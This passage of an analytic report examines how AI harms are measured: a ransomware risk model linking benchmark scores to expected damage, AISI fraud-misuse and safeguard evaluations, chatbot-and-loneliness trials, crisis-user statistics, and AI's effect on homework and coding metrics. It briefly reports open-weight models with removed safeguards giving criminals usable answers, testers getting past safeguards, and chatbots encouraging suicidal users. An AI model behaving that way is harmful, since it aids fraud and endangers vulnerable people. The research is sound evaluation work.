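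Murray and colleagues roughly estimate the **number of attackers** in several steps. They assume that about 700 individuals or groups carry out ransomware attacks, and that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They estimate that 40% of the 200 attack companies of the size in this scenario, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those that do both get in by the scenario's route. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range from one to 40.

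They estimated the number of **attempts** in three ways. The time each attack takes suggests a limit of 150 per group per year, past successes suggest 350, and the income a group needs to stay motivated suggests 400. They settled on 200.

The second and third of these estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, but the model's own figure is 6.4%. With that figure, the same calculations would give roughly 550 and 625 attempts, so the total could be too low. Outsiders can find this inconsistency only because Murray and colleagues published their working.

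For the probability of **success**, they divided the attack into stages based on a standard classification of hackers' tactics. The table leaves out two preparatory stages that they treat as certain to succeed. The second column gives their estimates without AI, and the third gives estimates for attackers with the best AI of autumn 2025:

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% |
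| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gaining wider permissions | 70% | 76% |
| Finding important systems and data | 85% | 81% |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 90% |
| Keeping control of the machines | 90% | 93% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 91% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% |
| All stages | 6.4% | about 11% |

No stage improves by more than 11 percentage points, but together the changes raise the chance of success by about 70%. This estimate is rough because it comes from multiplying the most likely values for each stage in the table, without accounting for the uncertainty around them.

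The **damage** from a successful attack is about $0.8 million. Most of this is the cost of recovery ($650,000). The rest is an average ransom of $165,000, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay $550,000 each. Without AI, the expected harm is then

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

### From benchmark scores to expected harm

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues linked each uncertain part of the model to one of the two benchmarks. They ranked the benchmark tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a given level. The experts estimated, for example, how often those attackers would get into a network. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

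Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached took part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so the experts estimated only the ransomware scenario above. For the others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different security specialists, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. The AI column in the table also comes from these simulated specialists.

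A computer then drew random values from the estimates 100,000 times and multiplied them each time, which gives a range of possible totals. For the ransomware scenario with the AI of autumn 2025, the middle 90% of the results ranged from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and none of the four factors was the main cause in every case.

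In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated specialists thought it might get in the way of highly skilled attackers, but part of the reduction seems to be a statistical artefact. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model calculates the average as

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

If the number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 40 and is most likely 10, the average is 13.5. If a simulated specialist also gives 10 as the most likely number but a range of 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The expected harm falls by 26% only because the specialist's estimate was more confident.

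### When one stage limits the rest

In a model that multiplies every factor, doubling the probability of success at any one stage doubles the total harm. This result can be badly wrong if attackers have limited time. Suppose each of ten groups tries to break into 200 networks a year and gets into 30% of them, or 60. Its members must do the remaining work by hand and have time for at most 66 networks a year. They succeed in 20% of the networks they work on, and each success does $0.8 million of damage.

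| | Networks entered per group | Networks worked on | Successes per group | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 60 | 12 | $96 million |
| AI doubles the chance of getting in | 120 | 66 | 13.2 | $106 million |
| AI does the remaining work | 60 | 60 | 12 | $96 million |
| AI does both | 120 | 120 | 24 | $192 million |

Doubling the chance of getting into a network raises the harm by only 10%, because the groups run out of time. Automating the work after entry has no effect by itself, because each group already has time for every network it enters. Together, the two changes double the harm. An evaluator who tested each capability separately could therefore conclude that neither mattered much.

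Murray and colleagues set the number of attempts according to how many attacks a group has time for, but their formula has no limit that takes effect when an earlier stage improves. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating measurement on the tasks that hold attackers back. A risk model could help identify those tasks, provided it includes such limits.

### How far to trust the model

The main advantage of a causal risk model is that people can see and change its assumptions. If better backups cut the success rate of encryption from 80% to 40%, the ransomware model would predict half as much harm. A critic could object that ransomware groups would switch to stealing data without encrypting it, as one well-known group has increasingly done. Both sides would then know which assumption they disagreed about.

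Murray and colleagues also compared their no-AI estimates with real data. If every ransomware attacker earned as much as those in the scenario, ransom payments would total about $600 million a year, fairly close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This gives some support to the no-AI estimates, but it doesn't test the links between benchmark scores and harm.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that those links rest on judgement, and some are tenuous. For example, they link the success of ransom negotiations to Cybench scores on the grounds that some Cybench challenges involve cryptography. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, perhaps because the expert overlooked that figure. The simulated specialists' probability estimates were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70%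 lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

A higher benchmark score also doesn't cause attacks by itself. Like any correlate of uplift, the score could stop correlating with uplift if developers train models on similar questions or if models solve every task in both benchmarks.

Another weakness is that the model leaves out defenders' use of AI, which could make its estimates too high. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, but AI would still have some effect on defence.

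They recommend against using their exact figures for decisions, which is sensible given the wide ranges. But a company that rejects the model still has to decide how much a higher benchmark score matters, and it may make similar guesses without writing them down. Human trials could replace some of the guesses. For example, a larger version of the RAND trial could estimate how much AI raises novices' chance of success at each stage. No trial could recruit state hackers to attack real governments, so parts of the model would still depend on experts.

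### Fraud and the effect of safeguards

Fraud is harder to turn into a challenge with a flag, because success depends on deceiving a person. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* instead scores language models' answers to a simulated series of requests from a criminal. In early 2026 the institute published results from more than 20,000 tests of 14 models in three scenarios: romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft. The scoring rules, which AISI developed with law-enforcement experts, covered whether criminals could use the answers directly and whether the answers were more informative than a basic web search.

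Most answers scored low, 88.5% on the first measure and 67.5% on the second. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialist insight. Almost all of these came from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. Larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful to criminals, and AISI concludes that safeguards matter more than capability.

The averages probably understate the risk, because criminals can choose the most helpful model. If two of the 14 models gave usable answers 40% of the time and the other 12 never did, the average would be only 5.7%. The tests also covered only text, while many scams now use AI-generated voices or video. Because the tests involved no victims, they measure how much help a criminal receives, not how much money people lose.

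Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get around any safeguards, but suggest multiplying the expected harm by the probability that they succeed. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who pays testers to try to misuse an AI model and records how much effort they need. The developer then uses an "uplift model" to combine these results with evidence about the AI model's capabilities and likely attackers, and to estimate how much misuse the extra effort would prevent. The developer keeps testing after release and strengthens the safeguards if the estimated risk becomes too high.

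This gives test results a clear role in decisions, but the estimate depends on which attackers give up. Suppose safeguards make 80% of would-be attackers give up. If all attackers would have done equal harm, the harm falls by 80%. But the most determined attackers are often the most capable. If the 20% who persist would have caused 60% of the harm, the harm falls by only 40%. Paid testers can show how long it takes to get past a safeguard, but not how long a real criminal would keep trying.

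## Chatbots and mental health: heavy use, loneliness and randomised assignment

People who use chatbots the most tend to report more loneliness and more emotional dependence on them. Studies of chatbots and mental health can often measure something close to the harm itself, because researchers can ask volunteers how lonely they feel, whereas they can't launch a real ransomware attack for a trial. It is much harder to tell whether using the chatbot affected how lonely the volunteers feel.

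Chatbots might make people lonelier, for example by taking up time they would have spent with friends. Lonely people might also turn to chatbots for company. Or a confounder could cause both loneliness and heavy chatbot use, as when somebody moves to a new city, loses touch with friends and has more free time. Taking the chatbot away would reduce loneliness only if the chatbot was contributing to it.

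Chatbot use could even correlate with greater loneliness while reducing it. Suppose people who later use chatbots start at 3.0 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, other people score 2.0, and chatbots lower users' scores to 2.8. Users would still score 0.8 points higher than other people, although the chatbots had made them less lonely.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined a study of ordinary ChatGPT use with a randomised trial. OpenAI ran the project with the MIT Media Lab.

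In the study of ordinary use, researchers used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model calling someone "honey". They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who were among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They also received 4,076 survey responses.

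The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority in either group did. The classifiers showed larger differences, with some signs more than twice as common among power users. Even among power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few did so in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI points out that averages for the whole platform may not show effects on such a small group.

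These data can't separate the rival explanations, because the survey was a voluntary pop-up and everyone in the study used ChatGPT. The researchers also followed about 6,000 power users over three months. Emotional use increased for some of them, but the researchers could not tell whether the model or events in their lives caused this.

The trial lasted 28 days and asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned two things:

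- **Format:** text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one.
- **Conversation:** personal topics (such as a treasured memory), non-personal topics (such as budgeting), or no set topic.

There were nine conditions, and each had about 109 people by the end. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

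On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every condition included it. In the trial reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students in the control group, who did not have the AI, also became less lonely over the semester.

The differences between conditions were small. OpenAI reports that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. In the analysis of conversation type and time spent, the largest interaction between the two had a standardised coefficient of 0.05. Loneliness at the start was a far better predictor of loneliness at the end.

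Another weakness is that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. If people who found the chatbot upsetting tended to leave, the average outcome among those who stayed would look too good. If more of these people left one condition than another, the comparison between conditions would be biased too.

### Participants chose how long to talk

The trial's most worrying result was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end and socialised less. The heaviest users also became more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers randomly assigned only the format and type of conversation. Participants chose how long to talk, so this result is observational even though it comes from a randomised trial. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab acknowledge that it does not establish causation.

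Phang and colleagues adjusted for participants' loneliness using a questionnaire from before the trial. This helps, but it can't account for changes during the trial. Somebody whose relationship ends in the second week, for example, may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

The other problem is that questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly. Suppose that heavy users are truly 1 point lonelier than light users throughout the trial, that the chatbot has no effect, and that the first questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. The adjustment then removes only 0.8 points of the difference, and the remaining 0.2 points look like harm from heavy use.

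The study first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, when participants had already used the chatbot for several days. Adjusting for this measurement could hide any effect that appeared in the first week.

Time spent also complicates the comparison between voice and text. Phang and colleagues report that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users "when controlling for usage duration". But the format may influence how long people talk. The condition that combined an engaging voice with no set topic was the most common one among the heaviest tenth of users.

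Imagine that in each group a third of people have a good month, a third an ordinary one and a third a bad one. They finish with loneliness scores of 1, 2 and 3, whatever the chatbot does. In the text group, only people having a bad month talk for long. The engaging voice also draws in people having an ordinary month:

| | Text: average loneliness | Engaging voice: average loneliness |
|---|---|---|
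| Short use | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Long use | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Everyone | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Voice has no effect in this example, but controlling for duration makes it appear to reduce loneliness by half a point. The bottom row preserves the random assignment and correctly shows no effect.

Researchers could test the effect of heavy use by randomly assigning daily limits, such as 5 minutes for half the participants and 30 for the rest. Participants in the OpenAI trial averaged about 5 minutes a day, and nobody averaged as much as 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

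### Attachment without a change in well-being

The largest trial so far varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model to make it warmer or colder. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions for a short conversation every weekday over four weeks. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

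People became more attached to the friendlier versions. Compared with the colder ones, they raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 and the desire for future AI companionship by about the same amount. Participants also found the friendlier versions more engaging, but the difference shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

Kirk and colleagues found no effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The interval for social health, which covered loneliness and social connections, was −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals rule out a large average effect over four weeks. Attachment was therefore a poor proxy for changes in mental health in this trial, although harm might take longer to appear.

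The topic of conversation had a slightly larger effect. People who discussed emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. To find out whether emotional conversations harmed people or political ones helped them, Kirk and colleagues looked at another 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. This group's emotional health was about the same as that of people who had emotional conversations for a month, which suggests that political conversations helped. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so there is still no randomised comparison between regular use and almost none.

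Kirk and colleagues also estimate that for every 23 people who get a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more develops signs of dependency. They call this the "number needed to harm", but the "harm" is liking the AI less over time while becoming sadder when conversations end. Overall, 23% of participants fitted this pattern, but random fluctuations in both measures could put about 25% of people in each of the four possible patterns, so the 23% figure doesn't show that nearly a quarter were becoming dependent. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence that friendliness has an effect.

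### Compared with what?

Trials that include a group without a chatbot seem to conflict, partly because they compare chatbots with different alternatives. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in the group that texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two.

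The chatbot therefore reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, and less than messaging a human did. Replacing daily messages to a classmate with the chatbot would leave a student lonelier, though replacing a diary with it would not. The chatbot did improve mood more than journaling did, so a study that measured only mood after each conversation might have concluded that it helped with loneliness.

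The advantage of human contact may be exaggerated. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had briefly met in person first, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

An earlier experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that 15 minutes with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. People can feel less lonely straight after a conversation and still show no lasting change two weeks later. The comparison with humans also wasn't fully randomised, because participants whom the software couldn't pair with another person within a minute talked to a chatbot posing as a human instead. They may have differed from people who were paired quickly.

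*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of using Replika, a popular companion app, with playing word games. It found no significant overall effect on people's social lives. With only 183 participants, though, a standard calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed an effect several times larger than those Kirk and colleagues ruled out.

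*AI for Proactive Mental Health* found small benefits from an AI designed to support students' well-being. Students who had it felt slightly calmer, and their loneliness fell faster than the control group's. The effects on calm and on a broader measure of positive mood were about 0.04 standard deviations, and feelings of vigour did not change.

Giving up AI may also reduce loneliness. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compared chatbot users who were asked to give up AI for 14 days with others who were asked to give it up for one day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group (p = 0.028). Satisfaction with social interactions also rose more in that group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

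This design is the most direct test of whether existing users would be better off without AI. Its main weakness is that participants knew they were giving up AI, so some may have reported feeling less lonely because they expected the break to help.

Both results could be true. A well-being programme could help students who would not otherwise have used one, while people who already use general chatbots could benefit from a break. The average effects are all small, and none of the trials lasted long enough to measure effects after a year.

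### Following users for a year

Longer studies have had to observe people's own choices about chatbot use. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. Repeated surveys can show which change came first, but the results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted later increases in loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

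Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. The order of events also does not rule out a confounder. Someone who starts working from home might begin using a chatbot in the first month and feel isolated by the fourth, even if the chatbot played no part in the isolation.

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. But people who were still heavily engaged after a year spent less time with others in person, which was associated with lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human contact.

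They estimate the size of this indirect link by multiplying its two parts. For intensity of use, this gives

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

so a rise of one standard deviation in intensity goes with a fall of only 0.02 standard deviations in well-being through reduced contact. The direction is also uncertain, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once. People who had lost friends during the year might have turned to the chatbot as a result. And with 63% of the original participants missing from the second survey, the remainder may not represent Character.AI's users.

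The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that dependency and displacement have been documented in some groups of users, but that their causal effect on the whole population has not been measured. That seems right, although the deactivation trial makes a small average effect on loneliness more plausible.

### Counting users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week.

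These figures show how many vulnerable people a company's safeguards have to protect. If a model gave a dangerous reply to 1% of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning, about 12,000 people a week would receive one.

These figures do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Among a million users, 1,500 might show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If 1,500 would have been planning suicide without the chatbot, it had no net effect. If 1,000 would have been, it added 500 cases, and if 2,000 would have been, it prevented 500. The company's logs would look the same in all three situations. People in crisis may also seek out a chatbot because it is free and available at night, which would raise the percentage even if talking to it helped them.

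Small errors in detection can greatly distort such low percentages. Suppose that 1,000 of the million users are planning suicide and the classifier detects 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it adds 999 false alarms, so more than half of the people it flags are not planning suicide.

A weekly percentage also can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing how often the same people reappear. The yearly figure for users showing signs of suicidal planning would still be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, but 7.8% if they were entirely different people each week.

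### Harms too rare for a trial

A trial can find almost no average effect even if a chatbot severely harms a few people. If using a chatbot lowered the score of one person in 10,000 by three standard deviations on a scale of emotional health and affected nobody else, the average would fall by 0.0003 standard deviations. The margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial was more than 150 times larger.

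Counting severe events directly is also difficult. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people has a psychiatric emergency in a given year without a chatbot (p₀), and that chatbot use doubles this to 2 in 10,000 (p₁). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

n = 7.84 × 0.00029995 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

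Suppose 1 in 10,000 people has a mental health emergency each year, and chatbot use doubles that risk. To detect the increase, researchers would have to follow about 470,000 people for a year and keep half of them away from chatbots. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 8.6 million people. If 981 people used a chatbot for a year at the doubled risk, there would be an 82% chance that none of them had an emergency. But among 800 million users, the doubled risk would mean 80,000 additional emergencies a year.

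Trials may also exclude or protect the people most at risk. Kirk and colleagues rightly monitored their participants' welfare throughout, but a commercial chatbot's users may have nobody checking on them. Kirk and colleagues note that reports of mental health crises suggest vulnerable users can come to serious harm.

A case-control study needs far fewer people because it starts with people who have already had an emergency. Researchers compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar people who had no emergency. If 30% of the comparison group were heavy users and heavy use doubled the odds of an emergency, about 140 people per group would be enough. However, people whose mental health is getting worse may start using chatbots more before the emergency, so this design is open to reverse causation, which a trial would avoid.

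A large company could instead randomise its safeguards and count conversations that contain signs of crisis. Detecting a fall from 0.15% to 0.135% would take about a million users per group, which is feasible for ChatGPT. But this count is a proxy, and users who dislike being referred to a helpline might stop mentioning suicide without becoming any safer. Phang and colleagues also believe that people should knowingly agree to take part in experiments on their emotional well-being, and those who agree may differ from other users.

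### Whether a chatbot harmed one person

Families sued chatbot companies after the deaths of several young users. A court in such a case usually has to decide whether that particular user, rather than the average user, would probably have avoided the harm if the company had acted differently. In a civil case, "probably" generally means a chance of more than 50%.

Population data can help estimate the probability that a chatbot was necessary for a harmed user's outcome. If chatbot use never prevents the harm in question, this probability is (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, where p₁ is the risk of harm with chatbot use and p₀ is the risk without it. The same formula applies to cyberattacks that depend on AI. The probability exceeds 50% only if chatbot use more than doubles the risk.

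The formula can be badly wrong if chatbots help some people and hurt others. For example, 10 in every 100,000 people might attempt suicide without a chatbot. If the chatbot prevents 6 of these attempts but causes 6 by other people, the total is still 10. Even an enormous trial would then find no effect, and the formula would give a probability of zero that the chatbot was necessary for a given attempt. The true probability is 60%, because 6 of the 10 attempts that took place would not have happened without the chatbot.

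A randomised trial can't show whether a chatbot caused harm to a particular user, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot. A court may have other evidence, such as the user's conversations, medical history and messages to friends. If somebody with no earlier signs of suicidal thinking received detailed encouragement from a chatbot and acted on it within hours, the case for causation could be strong whatever the average effect. The case would be weaker if the person had made similar plans before using a chatbot. In either case, the court would still have to judge what the user would have done without the chatbot's replies.

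A regulator might reasonably look at the overall effect and allow a chatbot to stay available if it prevents as many deaths as it causes. The company might still owe something to the families of people the chatbot harmed, especially if a safer design could have kept the benefits.

### Testing replies on simulated users

Developers can test how a model treats vulnerable people without waiting for anyone to be harmed. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) presents 809 measures of good and bad behaviour, drawn from 26 existing and new benchmarks. Language models play teenagers and adults in six-turn conversations with the model under test, and another language model judges the replies. For example, when a simulated student asks for help, guiding their reasoning counts as beneficial and doing the task without explanation counts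 as harmful.

Across 48,540 conversations, ten leading models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of tests for harmful behaviour. The designers wrote the scenarios to put pressure on the models, so these results do not imply that nearly half of ordinary conversations are harmful.

No one appears to have validated the scores against what happens to users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts check whether the conversations were plausible and whether the judge was right. A majority of experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. That supports using the scores to describe the models' behaviour but, as in the customer-support example, not to predict how the replies affect users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues themselves argue that evaluations should ultimately relate behaviour to validated human outcomes.

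Kirk and colleagues' results suggest two reasons the relationship could be weak. Attachment was highest with a moderately friendly version of the model, so a benchmark that counted friendly behaviour would wrongly rank the friendliest version as the most likely to create attachment. Friendlier versions also increased the desire for AI companionship after four weeks of regular use but not after a single conversation, and six simulated turns can't reproduce a month of use.

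Researchers could validate ImpactBench by adapting the trial design meant to find correlates of uplift and measuring well-being over several months. Detecting a difference in well-being of 0.1 standard deviations between two models would require about 1,570 people per model.

Some measures are useful without such a trial. Clinicians do not need to know the average effect of giving a suicidal user instructions for self-harm to recognise that the reply is dangerous. For those measures, it matters more that the simulated user resembles a real person in crisis and that the judge recognises a bad reply. An overall score that combines them with hundreds of milder behaviours is harder to defend, because a model could improve its average by flattering people less while still failing the few tests where a bad reply could be fatal.

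## Schoolwork and software development: how AI distorts measures and control groups

Teachers use homework marks as a proxy for learning. Practice helps pupils learn, and for decades a good mark was decent evidence that a pupil had practised. Pupils can now get good marks by having a chatbot do the work, so AI can make marks a poor proxy for learning. AI can also spoil the randomised trials that researchers would use to measure its effects, because people in the control group often use AI too, or refuse to work without it.

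### Higher homework marks, lower exam marks

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students aged about 12 to 18 in one county in central China. The local education bureau supplied up to 30 months of homework marks and monthly closed-book exam results. In June 2025 it also asked the students when they had first used generative AI, and about 80% had done so by then. These are the estimated effects six to ten months after a student started, with scores as percentages of the average for students not using AI:

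| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | 100 | 118 |
| Time per assignment | 64 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Exam score | 100 | 80 |

Among students who did not use AI, those with better homework marks did better in exams, but among AI users with above-average homework marks, higher marks went with lower exam scores. The students with the highest marks were also the quickest. AI users with average marks took 62 minutes per assignment, while those 20% above average took 43.

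If AI caused both the rise in homework marks and the fall in exam scores, this is an example of the surrogate paradox, because AI improved the proxy and made the outcome worse. But a teacher can stop trusting homework marks without knowing what caused the fall in exam scores, because a high mark may now come from a pupil who has learned a lot or from one who has learned very little.

Strömberg and colleagues suggest that parents and teachers monitor the time and effort students put into homework instead of their marks. But time might not stay informative for long. The study measures it from when a student opens an assignment to when they submit it, so a student who knew someone was checking could leave the assignment open for an hour without working on it.

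### Whether AI caused the fall in exam scores

The students chose whether to use AI and when to start, so a plain comparison of users with non-users could mislead. Strömberg and colleagues instead use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's scores changed:

effect = (users' score after starting − users' score before) − (non-users' score after − non-users' score before)

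With rounded figures, this is (80 − 100) − (100 − 100) = −20. The subtraction removes any lasting difference between the groups, such as one group always having been better at exams, but not differences that appear at the same time as AI use. A student who loses interest in school in March might start using a chatbot that month and would have done worse in exams even without it. The method therefore assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount.

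Several results support this assumption. In the ten months before students started using AI, their exam scores were almost identical to those of non-users and moved in the same way. The fall also appears in county-wide exams, where every school sets the same questions. Only five students who were not using AI had their scores fall by more than 20% within six months. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so if sudden losses of interest were common, they would have lowered many non-users' scores too.

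The starting dates are less reliable because they come from students' memories, in some cases of events more than two years earlier. Teachers asked students to look up when they had registered for each AI tool, but Strömberg and colleagues could not tell whether they did. Scores did not start falling before the reported dates, as they would have if students had generally given dates that were too late. But a student who blames AI for bad marks might date their first use to the month when the marks began to fall, which would produce the same pattern as a real effect.

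The effect is also surprisingly large. A fall of 20% is 1.4 standard deviations of students' average exam scores. In mathematics alone, where scores vary more, the fall was 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations. Yet the time AI users saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of their weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that practice is an unusually effective way to learn, and that students who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource other work too. Both explanations are plausible, but the study has no data on the other work.

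Outside experts set and mark the entrance exams for high school and college, so these measure learning better than the monthly exams do. AI users scored about 7% lower on both. The paper's headline figures of 18% and 24% apply only to students who had been using AI for at least two years, and few students had started that early. The evidence for these estimates is also weaker, because each student takes an entrance exam only once or twice.

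The best support for a causal reading is a randomised trial of about 1,000 Turkish high-school students by Bastani and colleagues (2025), as reported by Strömberg and colleagues. Some of the students had an AI tutor that could answer their mathematics homework questions directly. The tutor improved their practice work but lowered their scores on a closed-book exam by 17%. Loss of interest cannot explain that result, because the students did not choose their group. AI therefore probably lowered exam scores in China, though the true effect could be well below 20%.

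Other uses of AI can have the opposite effect. Playtech's *AI la facultate* summarises a Harvard trial in which 194 physics students each took one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and one in class. Their median test score was 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, and the AI lesson took less time. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 52 trials and similar studies. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice problems than when it did their work, though neither use helped consistently. Only those 52 of the 1,686 papers tested the effects of specific interventions.

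In the Chinese data, AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. The losses were concentrated among students who spent less time, and these students made up 81% of those with more than five months' experience of AI. These results suggest, but may not establish, that AI does no harm to students who use it carefully. Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* infers that the students who took longer were probably using chatbots as personal tutors, and that AI helps those who use it intelligently.

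The study doesn't establish either claim. Nobody assigned students to work slowly, and those who worked slowly may have had stricter parents or understood the risks better. Strömberg and colleagues warn that the link between homework time and exam scores is not causal. Making the other students spend longer on homework might not help if they don't know how to learn from a chatbot.

### More code than software

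Coding activity has become a less reliable proxy for useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

Suppose a team used to make 100 changes to its code for every 10 releases. With the largest increase in activity, it would now make 280 changes and 13 releases. A manager who still relied on the old ratio would expect 28 releases. The number of changes still correctly indicates an improvement, unlike the homework marks of AI users, but it greatly exaggerates the size of that improvement.

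A likely reason is that writing code is only one step in producing software. Somebody still has to decide what is worth building, review the code and test it. If reviewers were already busy, faster coding mostly lengthens their queue. Similarly, ransomware groups gain little from entering more networks than they have time to exploit.

Releases and downloads are also proxies, and a company couldn't learn from these counts how much its customers gained. A developer can split one update into three releases without giving users anything more. And people have limited time to try new software, so total downloads might stay flat even if the software got better.

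### An AI tutor that few students opened

A randomised trial avoids the problem of students choosing whether to use AI, but only if researchers compare the right groups. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a trial with 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They grouped 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose 15 to add an AI tutor to their course websites. The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected.

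Among sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Playtech reports this difference as 4.12 points out of 100, based on 1,353 students. Across all courses, the difference was 2.88 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The abstract of an October version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the larger grade difference, and the later version adds the smaller one.

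Only 14.63% of the students with access used the tutor, and about 40% of those had a single session. The trial still compared all students with access to all students without it, so it estimated the effect of offering the tutor (the intention-to-treat effect).

Leaving out students who never opened the tutor would undo the randomisation. If students mostly open a tutor when they are struggling, users will have worse grades than non-users even if the tutor helps them.

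A tool that appeals to keen students creates the opposite bias. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study of Goblins, an AI tool for practising mathematics, among 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Students who used it to solve at least two problems a week went on to score 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay notes that the more frequent users may simply have been more motivated.

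The intention-to-treat effect was also the one the university needed, because it was considering whether to offer the tutor to all its students and could not make them use it.

### What the Maryland result would imply for each user

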